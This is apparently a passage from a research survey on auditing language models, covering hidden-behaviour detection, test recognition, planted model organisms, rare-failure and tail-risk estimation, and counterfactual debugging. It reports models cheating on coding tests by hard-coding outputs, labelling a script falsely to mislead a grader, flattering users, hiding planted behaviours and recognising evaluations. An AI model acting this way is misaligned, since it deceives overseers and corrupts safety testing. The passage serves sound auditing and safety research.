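The agent succeeded in 35.5% of audits with ordinary chat alone. It reliably found behaviours that show up in everyday answers, such as flattery. The best tools used a second model to write many varied inputs, ran the target on all of them and gave the agent the results. Three tools of this kind raised the success rate to 58.0%, 53.2% and 51.6%. When the agent could sample from the target in the same ways but had to write the inputs itself, its success rate was about 35%, no better than with chat. The gain therefore came from the number and variety of inputs. The gain was largest for models trained on documents, where the best tool succeeded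 in 86.6% of audits against the weaker concealment training and 82.6% against the stronger.

Internal tools had smaller and less consistent effects. The table shows the average result for five of them, compared with ordinary chat.

| How the model learned the behaviour | Training against admitting it | Effect of internal tools on the success rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Documents | Weaker | Up from 40.2% to 46.9% |
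| Demonstrations | Weaker | Roughly unchanged, at about 34% |
| Documents | Stronger | Down 3.5 percentage points |
| Demonstrations | Stronger | Down 3.8 percentage points |

Across all 56 models, these changes roughly cancel out. But one of the five tools did badly everywhere and lowered the average. It adds a fixed list of numbers to the model's activations to make its answers more honest, and agents that used it succeeded only 22.3% of the time. The other four averaged about three points above ordinary chat. Activation oracles were among the better internal tools, while sparse autoencoders added little overall.

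A sparse autoencoder clearly helped in one case. A model trained on documents was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when a user raised a specific law. The agent found this in one of 16 audits with chat alone and in eight with the sparse autoencoder, because features about regulation and criticism of government gave it a subject to ask about. It found the scepticism in 14 audits with activation oracles and in 15 with each of two input-generating tools. No internal tool helped with the model that favoured Anthropic's researchers, but with a tool that generated varied inputs, the agent found the favouritism in 15 of 16 audits of one version and 14 of 16 of another.

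The hardest models had learned from demonstrations and had the stronger training against admitting the behaviour. On these, nine of the 12 additional tools did worse than chat, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points.

### Why a good tool may not help its user

Some tools in AuditBench produced accurate clues about the planted behaviour without helping the agent to name it. Sheshadri and colleagues found three likely reasons.

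In two-thirds of the audits that offered one useful sampling method, the agent never used it. Other agents used their tools only to get answers the model would probably have given without them.

Tools could also distract the agents. One set of agents could read reports from Petri, a program that had already tested each target in a range of scenarios. Agents that read these reports questioned the target only about a third as often as agents with chat alone, and in half of these audits they used their questions to test theories from the reports. They were much better than agents with chat alone at finding a model that gave in to users who were wrong (41 of 64 audits, compared with 17), but worse at finding a model that withheld information to protect animals (37, compared with 60). The tool meant to increase honesty caused a different problem, because it often made models admit to misconduct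 that they had never learned.

Finally, agents sometimes had the right evidence but drew the wrong conclusion. One target cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results directly into its code. The sparse autoencoder returned a strong hint, a feature about the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agents asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the cheating.

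People who used explanations had similar trouble, so part of the problem is how the tools are used. Sheshadri and colleagues expect careful tool design to matter less as agents become more capable. Their auditor, Haiku 4.5, was a small model even at the time, and a stronger one might get more from the same clues.

### When the model's explanation is missing or false

An auditor can also simply ask a model why it gave an answer. If the explanation is accurate, an internal tool may have nothing to add. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, state this as a limit on how much any tool can improve the best possible predictions of a model's answers:

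$$\text{gain in accuracy}\le\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,I(Y;W\mid D,V,X)}$$

Here $Y$ is the model's yes-or-no answer to a new input $X$. The auditor already has some example answers, $D$, and the model's explanation, $V$. The tool's output is $W$, and $I$ measures how much $W$ reduces the remaining uncertainty about $Y$. If the explanation gives the whole rule, $I$ is zero and the tool can't help, however well it works.

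To test this, Zhong and colleagues trained 720 small models to follow hidden rules. Each input had ten labelled fields, such as a film's year of release, and each rule used one to four of them. A third of the models learned to give no explanation, a third to describe their rule accurately, and a third to describe a false rule that used entirely different fields. An AI agent saw ten of a model's answers, usually with one extra source of information, and had to predict the model's answers to other inputs. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions.

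| Information | No explanation | Accurate explanation | False explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ten answers only | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| Ten answers and the model's explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Ten answers and gradient attribution | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Ten answers and RelP, a more elaborate gradient method | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Ten answers and a sparse autoencoder | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |

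When the models' self-explanations were accurate, no internal tool did better than those explanations. When explanations were absent or false, the two gradient methods improved accuracy by about three to five percentage points, and the other internal tools gave no reliable benefit. Each figure has a 90% confidence interval of roughly ±2 points. No agent in this comparison had both an explanation and an internal tool, so the table doesn't show whether the two work better together.

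In practice, an auditor often doesn't know whether an explanation is accurate. Based on the figures in the table, relying on the explanation works better than relying on RelP only if the explanation has more than about a 70% chance of being accurate. RelP is safer when the auditor has little reason to trust the model, because RelP's results hardly depend on the model's description of itself.

RelP was more useful for finding the relevant fields than for predicting answers. On a 100-point scale that rewards naming the right fields and penalises naming wrong ones, it scored 78.4 without an explanation, compared with 61.6 for ten answers alone. Agents that knew the right fields still had trouble working out the exact cut-off values. But in debugging, knowing that a decision depends on a particular field is a large part of finding the cause.

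Zhong and colleagues also examined why most of the other tools failed. In models that decided whether to buy a car, they measured what determined the score each tool gave a field, such as the car's colour. With RelP, about 56% of the variation in scores depended on whether the field was part of the hidden rule. With the logit lens, a tool that converts activations into likely words, only 2% depended on this, and 47% depended on which field it was. The logit lens showed that the model represented the car's colour, for example, but not whether colour affected the decision.

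The experiment favored the tools, because the fields had names and the rules were short. Even so, basic gradient attribution was only about as accurate as a simple program that took a vote among decision trees that fit the ten answers. The program was given no other information about the rules except that they were decision trees. An AI research agent then spent more than 25 hours and about \$600 trying to improve on RelP. Its best method gained one or two percentage points.

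### Written reasoning

Many recent language models write out their reasoning before they answer. People can read this reasoning without special tools, and it can reveal a plan that the final answer leaves out. But the written reasoning may also omit what matters most. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a training task in which Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, had to write a script without using macros (stored sequences of commands). It used one anyway and added a line that labelled the script macro-free. Nothing in its written output explained why. The natural language autoencoder's descriptions suggested that the model treated the line as a way to mislead its grader.

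The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests models before their release, warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. If models' written reasoning becomes less reliable, auditors will more often face the kind of model for which a tool that reads internals helped in Pando.

### What internal tools have found in real audits

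The strongest evidence for internal tools comes from cases in which a model's outputs looked fine. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic tested it in simulated situations where it could do something harmful. In one, the model learned that an engineer planned to shut it down and was having an affair, which it could use for blackmail. In one run of this scenario, the model did not blackmail the engineer, and its written reasoning never mentioned a test, but the natural language autoencoder described the model's activations with phrases such as "constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

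Good behaviour in such a test is much weaker evidence of safety if the model has detected the test, because it may behave differently in real use. More tests of the same kind won't solve this, since the model may detect those too.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for such signs across 16 sets of tests. They sampled 50 positions from each of the model's responses and counted the response if any description referred to being tested. They counted more than 5% of responses on ten of the sets, and on seven of those the model never mentioned a test in its output. According to Anthropic, the rate was 16% on a test of destructive behaviour while coding and 26% on a well-known set of programming problems, but under 1% in conversations with real users.

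Nobody can check directly whether the model had recognised a test, but the researchers checked whether the measured rate changed as expected. When they rewrote the test prompts to look more like real requests, the rate fell or stayed the same in all 11 sets they tried. It rose when they pushed the activations towards a pattern associated with being tested, and fell when they pushed them in the opposite direction. The measure also misses cases. Across the whole blackmail test, the model wrote that it suspected a test more often than the tool detected its suspicion, probably because 50 positions are a small part of a long response.

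In another case, the tool helped researchers find the cause of an obvious error. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, Arabic or another language. The tool's descriptions referred to the other language well before the answer began, as though the user were "really" a Russian speaker. This made the researchers suspect that someone had translated prompts in the training data into English but left the answers in the original language. They searched the data and found such examples, which they could then remove.

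White-box access also allows auditors to retrain a model as well as read its activations. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that retrains a small part of a model on a fixed set of examples. In controlled settings, this revealed planted behaviours even when the auditor didn't know what would trigger them. The method could save auditors a long search through possible inputs, but researchers have yet to compare it properly with other methods.

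### Doubts about the descriptions

Natural language autoencoders often produce descriptions with false details. One wrongly described a text as containing the phrase "Wearing my white jacket". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more reliable than specific details, and that claims were more likely to be true if they recurred at several positions in the text. They could establish this only for claims about the text, because those can be checked against the text itself. Whether the same patterns hold for claims about the model's reasoning is unknown.

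Accurate reconstruction doesn't guarantee true descriptions either. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* tested autoencoders for a smaller model after replacing the initial training summaries with implausible statements. The resulting tool rebuilt activations almost as well as a normal one, even though 99.3% of its statements were implausible. The plausibility of a normal tool's descriptions may therefore depend a good deal on the summaries used in its initial training.

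Auditors may also not have needed the tool to think of the right cause. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, went back to four published cases, including the one about switching languages, and found that Claude Opus could guess the cause of each from a description of the behaviour alone. Three of the paper's four authors had also worked on the tool, so the criticism doesn't come from a rival group. The result doesn't prove that the auditors would have made the same guess at the time, or picked it out from several others. It is also weaker against the evidence on test recognition, where nothing in the model's behaviour needed explaining. An auditor could ask the model whether it had recognised a test, but would then have to trust its answer.

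### Whether planted behaviours resemble natural errors

Most of the evidence that tools for reading a model's internals help comes from planted behaviours, and the way researchers plant them may leave unusually clear traces. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) planted three harmless quirks in small models: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in any military discussion. They used seven training methods and adjusted them so that each quirk appeared about equally often whichever method was used. Differences in how easily a tool found the same quirk would then come mainly from the training method.

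Activation oracles led an AI investigator to the right quirk 41.1% of the time on average. The rate fell to 10.8% when the researchers instead mixed the quirk into the model's original training, which is closer to how a natural fault might arise, and to 16.3% when they trained new models on the first models' answers. These two approaches made every quirk harder for activation oracles to find in both underlying models. The ranking of the other methods often changed with the quirk, the tool and the underlying model. Sparse autoencoders gave so little useful information that the researchers left them out of the main results.

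Even these figures depended on comparing the altered model with the original, which generally gave the tools their best results, but many of the most capable models have no earlier version that lacks only the fault. However, all the models tested had only about a billion parameters, and results for much larger ones might differ.

Planted behaviours can be unrealistic in other ways. *How to train your model organism* (2026) proposes that a good test model must reliably show the planted behaviour, remain about as capable as the original, and produce text and activations that look natural. According to the paper, the reports on the 2025 auditing game and the experiments of Szablewski and colleagues measured only the first of these.

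Some differences make the test harder. The AuditBench models had extra training to stop them from admitting what they did, which makes the behaviour harder to find through chat. A hospital's X-ray classifier would not have had this training. But the agents in AuditBench also knew that there was something to find and could make ten guesses, whereas an engineer checking a new classifier may not suspect a fault. An agent that found a genuine fault in the original model would get no credit, because only the planted behaviour counted.

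The largest difference between planted behaviours and natural errors may be what an auditor has to look for. A planted behaviour often shows up in the activations as a subject unrelated to the input, such as submarines in an answer about gardening, so an auditor can look for whatever seems out of place. The cause of a natural error is usually an ordinary part of the input, like the hospital tag on an X-ray. A tool that lists everything the model has represented will list the tag, but may not show that the tag determined the answer. This may be why Karvonen and colleagues found no benefit from three tools that read a model's internals on natural behaviours, although all three had helped auditors to find planted ones.

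## Searching for rare failures and estimating how often they occur

The most helpful tools in AuditBench ran the model on many varied inputs instead of examining its internals. Testers can do even better if they can predict which inputs are likely to cause a failure.

Testers may search for a single input on which the model fails, stopping when they find one (failure search), or they may estimate the probability that it fails in normal use (risk estimation). They can find a failure without knowing how often it happens, and can sometimes estimate a failure rate without having seen a failure.

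### Learning from weaker versions of an agent

Uesato and colleagues attempted both tasks with two kinds of simulated agent. One had to keep a humanoid body standing, and the other had to drive around a track without hitting a wall. Each attempt, or episode, has a starting condition $x$, such as the humanoid's first pose or the shape of the track. Normally $x$ is random, but a tester can choose it instead. The tester cannot control other random events during the episode.

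If the tester knew how likely each starting condition was to cause a failure, the fastest way to find one would be to run the agent repeatedly from the riskiest condition. A neural network can learn to predict these probabilities, but it needs examples of failure, and a good agent rarely fails. The median humanoid agent fell about once in 110,000 episodes, so 300,000 episodes would contain about three falls.

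However, the agent had fallen much more often earlier in its training, and the training records already contained those falls. Uesato and colleagues trained their predictor on these records, leaving out the very beginning, when the agent failed too often for its falls to be informative. The predictor's inputs were the starting condition, the stage of training and the amount of random noise in the agent's movements. Its output, $f(x)$, is the estimated probability of failure from $x$.

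The search then repeats four steps:

1. Draw a batch of starting conditions at random from normal use (10,000 for the humanoid, 1,000 for the car).
2. Compute $f(x)$ for each of them, which is far cheaper than running the agent.
3. Run the agent from the starting condition with the highest $f(x)$.
4. If the agent succeeds, start again with a new batch.

Every starting condition comes from the ordinary distribution, so any failure the search finds could also happen in normal use. The search draws a new batch each time because otherwise one harmless starting condition that the predictor wrongly scored high could take up all the tests.

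For the median humanoid agent, the search needed 33 episodes on average to find a fall, and the median speed-up over random testing was 3,100-fold. For driving, it needed five episodes instead of about 1,000, a 198-fold speed-up. Although the humanoid stayed upright in about 97% of the episodes the predictor selected, the predictor raised the chance of a fall from one in 110,000 to one in 33. This cut the expected search time from 77 hours to six minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor.

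A simpler method is to rerun the starting conditions that caused failures during training. For the humanoid, this took a median of 10,000 episodes to find a failure. One of the five humanoid agents had learned to handle all of those starting conditions but still fell when started from others, so the method found no failures for that agent.

### Turning selected tests into a failure rate

One fall in 33 episodes does not mean that the humanoid falls 3% of the time, because the tester deliberately picked difficult poses. Importance sampling corrects for this. The tester draws starting conditions from a distribution $Q$ that favours difficult ones, then gives each result a weight that undoes the favouritism:

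$$\hat p=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}W_t\,C_t,\qquad W_t=\frac{P(X_t)}{Q(X_t)}$$

Here $X_t$ is the starting condition of test $t$, and $C_t$ is 1 if the agent failed and 0 if it succeeded. $P(X_t)$ is how likely that starting condition is in normal use, and $Q(X_t)$ is how likely it is in the test.

Suppose icy roads make up 1% of normal trips, and a tester makes them half of 1,000 test drives. Each icy test has a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, and each of the others has a weight of 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. If the car crashes in ten of the icy tests and none of the others, the estimated failure probability is:

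$$\hat p=\frac{10\times0.02}{1{,}000}=0.0002$$

That is one crash in 5,000 trips. In 1,000 random test drives, the tester would most likely have seen no crashes.

Uesato and colleagues prove that the estimate varies least when the test distribution $Q(x)$ is proportional to $P(x)\sqrt{f(x)}$, provided that $f$ is accurate. To sample this way, the tester draws a starting condition from normal use and keeps it with probability $\sqrt{f(x)}$. A pose with a 4% chance of causing a fall has a 20% chance of being kept, and a pose with a 0.01% chance of causing a fall has a 1% chance. The riskier pose is 400 times as likely to cause a fall but only 20 times as likely to be kept. The tester therefore still tests some conditions that look safe, where a failure would have a large weight in the estimate.

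The table compares this method with random testing. The first two rows give the average number of episodes needed for the median agent. The last two give the number needed for a 95% chance that the estimated failure rate is within a factor of three of the true one.

| Task and method | Humanoid | Driving |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Find one failure, random tests | 110,000 | 1,000 |
| Find one failure, guided tests | 33 | 5 |
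| Estimate the failure rate, random tests | 510,000 | 11,000 |
| Estimate the failure rate, guided tests | 15,000 | 750 |

Guided testing made estimation 34 times more efficient for the humanoid, much less than the 3,100-fold gain for search. An estimate has to include every kind of failure that contributes much to the total, whereas a search only has to find one weak spot.

Estimates also help developers choose between agents. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of the humanoid agent, saved at different points in training. Random testing found no failures in 36 of them, so a developer relying on it could only have picked one of the 36 at random. With guided estimates, the researchers picked a version more than three times as reliable as the random choice. Reliability rose and fell during training, so simply taking the last version would not have been safe.

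### When the final agent fails in new ways

The method depends on weaker agents failing in similar ways to the final one. In the ideal case, the failure probability is a product of two parts:

$$f(x,\theta)=g(x)\,h(\theta)$$

The function $g(x)$ is the difficulty of the starting condition $x$, and $h(\theta)$ is the weakness of the agent $\theta$. The final agent fails too rarely for anyone to learn its $h$ accurately, but an error in $h$ only multiplies every prediction for that agent by the same number, which changes neither which condition looks worst nor the final estimate. The predictor therefore only has to learn $g$, and weak agents provide plenty of data for that.

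If later training introduces a new fault, the predictor has no examples of it and may rate the conditions that trigger it as safe. The search will then concentrate on old weaknesses. The estimate is still correct on average, as long as every condition that can cause a failure has some chance of being tested, but any single estimate can be badly wrong.

To see why, suppose the car in the example above also crashes in a certain kind of tunnel, which it meets on one trip in 5,000. No earlier version had this fault, so the tester doesn't favour tunnels. The true failure rate is now two in 5,000. In about 90% of test runs, the 500 tests without ice include no such tunnel, and the tester still reports roughly one in 5,000. In most of the remaining runs, a single tunnel crash with a weight of 1.98 raises the estimate to about 11 in 5,000. The average over many runs is right, but a tester who does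 only one run will usually report about half the true rate.

Uesato and colleagues acknowledge this danger and describe some protection against it. A predictor trained on weak agents tends to overestimate risk, and the humanoid predictor gave higher failure probabilities to poses unlike any in its training data. Testers can also run random tests alongside the guided ones, which at most doubles the amount of testing. But random tests only reveal new faults that are common enough to show up in them.

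### Simple mazes that defeated capable agents

Another kind of search needs no record of earlier failures. In *Uncovering Surprising Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning via Worst-Case Analysis*, Ruderman, Everett and colleagues asked whether the environments used to train and test agents are biased in ways that let good average performance hide some weaknesses. They produced the mazes mentioned earlier, which defeated agents that on average navigated as well as people.

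According to Kohli and colleagues, the search directly minimised the agent's expected reward by trying different environments, without using any information from inside the agent. This works when the agent's results vary by degree. If the agent reaches the goal less often in one maze than in another, the search can build on the maze where it does worse. With a humanoid that almost never falls, the search has no such differences to follow, because nearly every pose has the same result.

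Because this search doesn't learn from weaker agents, it may find faults that they never had. The mazes it found were surprisingly simple, so a tester who tried only complicated ones would have missed them. Their simplicity also suggests that the agents being tested had failed to learn something basic about navigation.

The search did not establish how often such failures happen, though, and removing walls may have made some mazes even less like the usual ones.

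### Forecasting from the queries that came closest

Language models add another source of randomness, because the same query can produce a thousand refusals and then a harmful answer. Jones and colleagues call the chance that a query $x$ produces a given behaviour its elicitation probability, $p(x)$. Testers can estimate it by sampling many answers to the same query. Queries that each got one safe answer may still have very different elicitation probabilities, and testers can use the highest of these to anticipate what a larger set of queries might produce.

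To extrapolate from them, Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability into a score, using natural logarithms:

$$\psi=-\log(-\log p)$$

The score rises with $p$ but spreads tiny probabilities further apart. When the researchers plotted the highest scores against the logarithm of the number of queries, the points fell roughly on a straight line. To make a forecast, they fitted a line to the ten highest scores in the test set and extended it.

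In an invented example, one query in 100 has a score of at least −2.0, and one in 1,000 has a score of at least −1.5. The score therefore rises by 0.5 each time the number of queries grows tenfold:

$$\psi(n)=-3+0.5\log_{10}n$$

| Share of queries that score at least this high | Score | Elicitation probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 (measured) | −2.0 | 0.06% |
| 1 in 1,000 (measured) | −1.5 | 1.1% |
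| 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | −1.0 | 6.6% |
| 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | −0.5 | 19% |

Among 100,000 queries, a developer should expect about one that produces the behaviour at least 19% of the time, although the worst query in a test set of 1,000 did so only 1.1% of the time. The forecast is sensitive to small measurement errors. If that 1.1% had been measured as 0.7%, the forecast would have been 11%, and if it had been measured as 1.7%, 29%. Fitting the line to ten points instead of two makes it steadier, but it still depends on which queries happened to be in the test set.

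The straight line has some theory behind it. Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. It shows that, for a wide range of distributions, the maximum of a large sample approaches one of three shapes. For the shape called a Gumbel distribution, the chance of exceeding a high score $s$ falls exponentially:

$$\log P(\psi>s)\approx-\frac{s-\mu}{\beta}$$

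Here $\mu$ and $\beta$ are constants, so the right-hand side is a straight line in $s$. Jones and colleagues have only an informal argument that elicitation scores should follow this shape and not one of the other two. The argument relies on an analogy with how language models improve with more training. The main support for the method is therefore the accuracy of its forecasts.

### How accurate the forecasts were

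Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. The researchers used 100 to 1,000 of them as a test set and forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. To save computation, they usually measured the probability of one fixed sentence containing the harmful information, which they could calculate without sampling any answers.

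The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. When the researchers used 900 queries to forecast the result for 90,000, this rose to 86%. The average error across all settings was still a factor of about 50, which suggests that the forecasts that missed were often very far off.

For safety, an underestimate is usually worse than an overestimate. The method underestimated the highest probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. Most queries are nowhere near producing the behaviour, and they largely determine the shape of the bell curve, whereas the straight line is fitted without them.

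The highest elicitation probability is only one measure of risk. A developer may care more about the chance that at least one answer is harmful when each of $n$ queries gets one answer:

$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}\big(1-p(x_i)\big)$$

The chance of getting at least one harmful answer can be high even if no single query is very dangerous. If each of 100,000 queries has a one in 100,000 chance of eliciting a harmful answer, the chance that at least one does is 63%. Forecasts of this risk from 1,000 queries had an average error of 1.3 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, or a factor of about 20, compared with a factor of more than 300 for forecasts using the bell curve.

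Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller test with whole answers instead of a fixed sentence, sampling at least 100 answers per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counting an answer as harmful if it contained a key term. In three cases out of four, the forecasts correctly predicted whether any query would have an elicitation probability above 50%. In another experiment, the researchers had a model answer multiple-choice questions under many standing instructions of the kind a developer might write. They forecast the highest probability, across a large set of these instructions, that the model would choose an undesirable answer, such as a power-seeking or self-preserving one. The average error was five percentage points, compared with 12 for the bell curve. However, a model's multiple-choice answers may not match its behaviour elsewhere.

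All these forecasts assume that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution. An attacker who learns from each refusal breaks this assumption, and so does a new group of users with different requests. The experiments also covered far fewer queries than a popular chatbot receives. Going from 1,000 queries to 90,000 extends the line by a factor of 90, while going to a billion would extend it by a factor of a million. Nobody has checked whether the line stays straight that far.

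### Measuring a query's risk with fewer answers

Using one fixed sentence means the calculation takes little compute, but a model can give the same harmful information in many other words. Sampling whole answers avoids this problem but takes much more compute. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) first sampled 10,000 answers to each of 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely answer, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. With 10,000 random answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For another model, Phi-4, the share rose from 1% to 27%.

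To reduce the number of samples, Angell and colleagues used importance sampling on the answers instead of the queries. They altered the model's activations to make an unsafe copy that gives harmful answers more often, sampled from the copy and weighted each answer $y$ by:

$$W=\frac{P_{\text{original}}(y\mid x)}{P_{\text{unsafe}}(y\mid x)}$$

If the unsafe copy is 1,000 times as likely as the original to give a particular harmful answer, that answer counts as a thousandth of a failure. The unsafe copy plays the same role as the clumsy early agents in the humanoid experiment and has the same weakness. If the original gives a kind of harmful answer that the copy rarely gives, the estimate will usually be too low.

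The method matched direct sampling with a tenth to a twentieth as many answers, and could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 answers. The check used 10,000 direct samples per request, so it provides little evidence about much smaller probabilities. The method also requires access to the model's weights and relies on another model to judge which answers are harmful.

These estimates can change greatly with the wording of a request. Angell and colleagues had a language model rephrase 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the target. For one request about spreading xenophobia, rephrasing raised the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B from about one in eight million to 28%. A low estimate for one wording is therefore poor evidence that a model handles the subject safely.

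The researchers then used extreme value theory, as Jones and colleagues had, to predict the worst query in one part of this collection from the estimates for the rest. The predictions were reliable, but they had split the collection at random, so rewordings of the same request could appear in both parts. This makes prediction easier than it would be for requests on new subjects.

### Favouring promising answers before they are finished

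Another approach is to leave the model unchanged and choose which of its unfinished answers to continue. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) start many answers at once, each with an equal weight. At intervals, they sort the unfinished answers into groups, then copy some answers in small groups and drop some in large ones, keeping each group's total weight the same.

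Suppose there are 100 unfinished answers with a weight of 0.01 each, and two of them seem to be heading towards something harmful. The program might make 50 copies in total of those two, dividing their combined weight of 0.02 equally among the copies, and keep 50 of the other 98, which share the remaining 0.98. Each copy then has a weight of 0.02 / 50 = 0.0004. If five of the copies end up harmful and nothing else does, the estimated probability of harm is 5 × 0.0004 = 0.002.

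The estimate is correct on average however the program sorts the answers, but bad sorting makes it unreliable. Liu and colleagues tested this on a small model that writes children's stories, with toxic stories as the rare failure. When they sorted unfinished stories only by how toxic they already were, the method did worse than random sampling, because the first few words rarely reveal how a story will end. Sorting by the model's activations early on and by toxicity later roughly halved the number of samples needed, a modest gain. Even in the best setting, the typical spread between runs was larger than the probability being estimated, which was about one in 80,000.

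The method had a clearer advantage when the researchers changed the definition of failure. They lowered the toxicity threshold, which made failures between six and seven times as common, and reused the samples they already had. Two methods that had favoured the original kind of failure, including the one from Angell and colleagues, underestimated the probability of failure by about 60%. The best versions of the new method were off by 1% or 2%. Developers often revise their definition of harm after release, and tests designed around the old definition may contain very few examples of the harms they have added.

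*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) also uses a children's story model, and counts a story as unwanted behaviour if it is too hard to read. It favours difficult stories during sampling, corrects for this, and compares the results with 4.2 million stories sampled directly. Small models and harmless stand-ins make such comparisons practical, but the comparisons do not show how well the methods work on the largest models.

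### Estimating a rate without finding a failure

Most of these methods need to produce at least one failure before they can report a rate above zero. This can be a problem, as the standard cryptographic function SHA-256 shows. It turns any input into a random-looking string of 256 bits. Finding an input that gives one particular string is practically impossible, but the chance that a random input gives it is easy to estimate at about one in $2^{256}$, because all the strings are about equally likely. Wu and Hilton (2024) use this example in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* to argue that understanding how a system works might yield a failure rate even when no search can find a failure.

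Wu and Hilton tested the idea on three very small language models that always gave their most likely next word or word fragment. The task was to estimate how often random text would make a model choose a particular one. They had run each model on about four billion inputs, so they knew the true probabilities, which were between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times.

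Two of the methods used importance sampling and searched for inputs that produced the chosen output. Another split each of the model's final activations into two parts and combined every first part with every second part, as if the parts were independent. This turned 65,536 real activations into about four billion artificial ones, and the method counted how many of them would produce the output. It could therefore estimate the output's probability even when none of the real activations produced it. Independence is only an approximation, though, and importance sampling did better overall.

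Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, question that ranking. For the rarest outputs, the importance-sampling methods often found no suitable input and returned an estimate of zero. Wu and Hilton had adjusted every method's estimates before scoring them, using the true probabilities to choose the adjustment. A tester could not do this in practice, because the true probabilities are what the tester is trying to estimate.

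Parulekar and Liu scored the methods without this adjustment and added one of their own, which divides a rare event into a series of more common ones:

$$P(s\ge L_K)=\prod_{k=1}^{K}P(s\ge L_k\mid s\ge L_{k-1})$$

The score $s$ measures how close an activation is to producing the chosen output, and the levels $L_1,\dots,L_K$ rise towards the score at which it does. The starting level $L_0$ is low enough to include every activation. At each level, the method discards the activations that score below it, copies the others and changes the copies slightly. The method could split a one-in-a-billion event into nine steps, each with a probability of one in ten. However, the changed activations come from a simplified statistical model of the real ones, so inaccuracies in that model cause errors in the estimate.

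When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, the new method did best on two of the three models and tied with Wu and Hilton's activation method on the third. When underestimates counted much more heavily, the activation method did better because it tends to overestimate. A developer deciding whether to release a model that might cause a catastrophe may prefer overestimates, while one who has to investigate every alarm may not.

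All these experiments involved a single word or word fragment and random text whose pieces were independent of each other. Real failures usually take many words or actions, and real queries have structure. So far, the activation methods have been shown to estimate a rate without an example of failure only in models small enough for researchers to check the answer by brute force.

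## Finding the cause of an error by changing the input

Developers who have found a failure and estimated its rate still need to know its cause before they can correct it, and further tests can help them find it. If an engineer suspects that a hospital tag makes her X-ray classifier output "arthritis", she can cover the tag, run the classifier again and see whether the output changes. She can do this without knowing which weights respond to the tag.

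### Changing one thing at a time

A counterfactual experiment changes one thing in the input, runs the model again and measures how much the error rate changes. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so one answer before the change and one after it are not enough. If $\hat p(x)$ is the share of errors in repeated answers to the original input $x$, and $\hat p(x')$ is the share for the edited input $x'$, the measured effect of the edit is:

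$$\Delta=\hat p(x')-\hat p(x)$$

Karvonen and colleagues describe an error by Gemma-3-27B, a language model from Google. The prompt asked it to explain a 50-line animation script that contained this function:

```
function randomNum(max, min) {
  return Math.floor(Math.random() * max) + min;
}
```

`Math.random()` produces a number from 0 up to, but not including, 1, and `Math.floor` rounds down. So `randomNum(10, 2)` picks a whole number from 0 to 9 and adds 2, which gives a result from 2 to 11. Gemma usually worked through these steps correctly but gave the range as 2 to 9, as if `max` were an upper limit. It got the range wrong in 26 of 30 answers. When an AI agent renamed the parameters `a` and `b`, which doesn't change what the function does, Gemma got the range wrong in only one of 30 answers.

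The error rate fell by 83 percentage points. Chance is not a plausible explanation, because even with a true error rate of 50% before and after, which gives the most random variation, the difference between two batches of 30 answers would have a standard deviation of only about 13 points.

The agent also tried other edits, to narrow down the cause and to test rival explanations.

| Edit | Answers with the wrong range |
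| --- | --- |
| None | 87% |
| Rename both parameters `a` and `b` | 3% |
| Rename both `multiplier` and `offset` | 10% |
| Rename both `range` and `offset` | 20% |
| Rename both `upper` and `lower` | 57% |
| Rename only `max`, to `a` | 17% |
| Rename only `min`, to `offset` | 7% |
| Show the function without the rest of the script | 93% |
| Add a comment explaining what the parameters do | 73% |
| Ask the model to look for bugs | 43% |

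The rest of the script can't be the cause, because the error was just as common without it. Names that suggest an upper and a lower limit caused the most errors, even when the names were not `max` and `min`. A programmer could predict from this result that Gemma will misread other functions with misleading names, though the agent tested only this function.

### Automating the investigation

Karvonen and colleagues call their method CHIVE, short for Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits. It has four steps:

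1. **Sample.** The model under study answers each of several thousand prompts 30 times. Most of the prompts come from real conversations with chatbots.
2. **Screen.** A second model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, reads the answers and looks for unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of them. It writes a yes-or-no question for recognising the behaviour.
3. **Investigate.** An agent edits the prompt in five to 15 ways and collects a new batch of answers each time. Another model applies the yes-or-no question to every answer.
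4. **Verify.** A judge, also a language model, scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation.

The yes-or-no question stays the same throughout an investigation, because an agent that could redefine the error after seeing the results could make almost any explanation fit.

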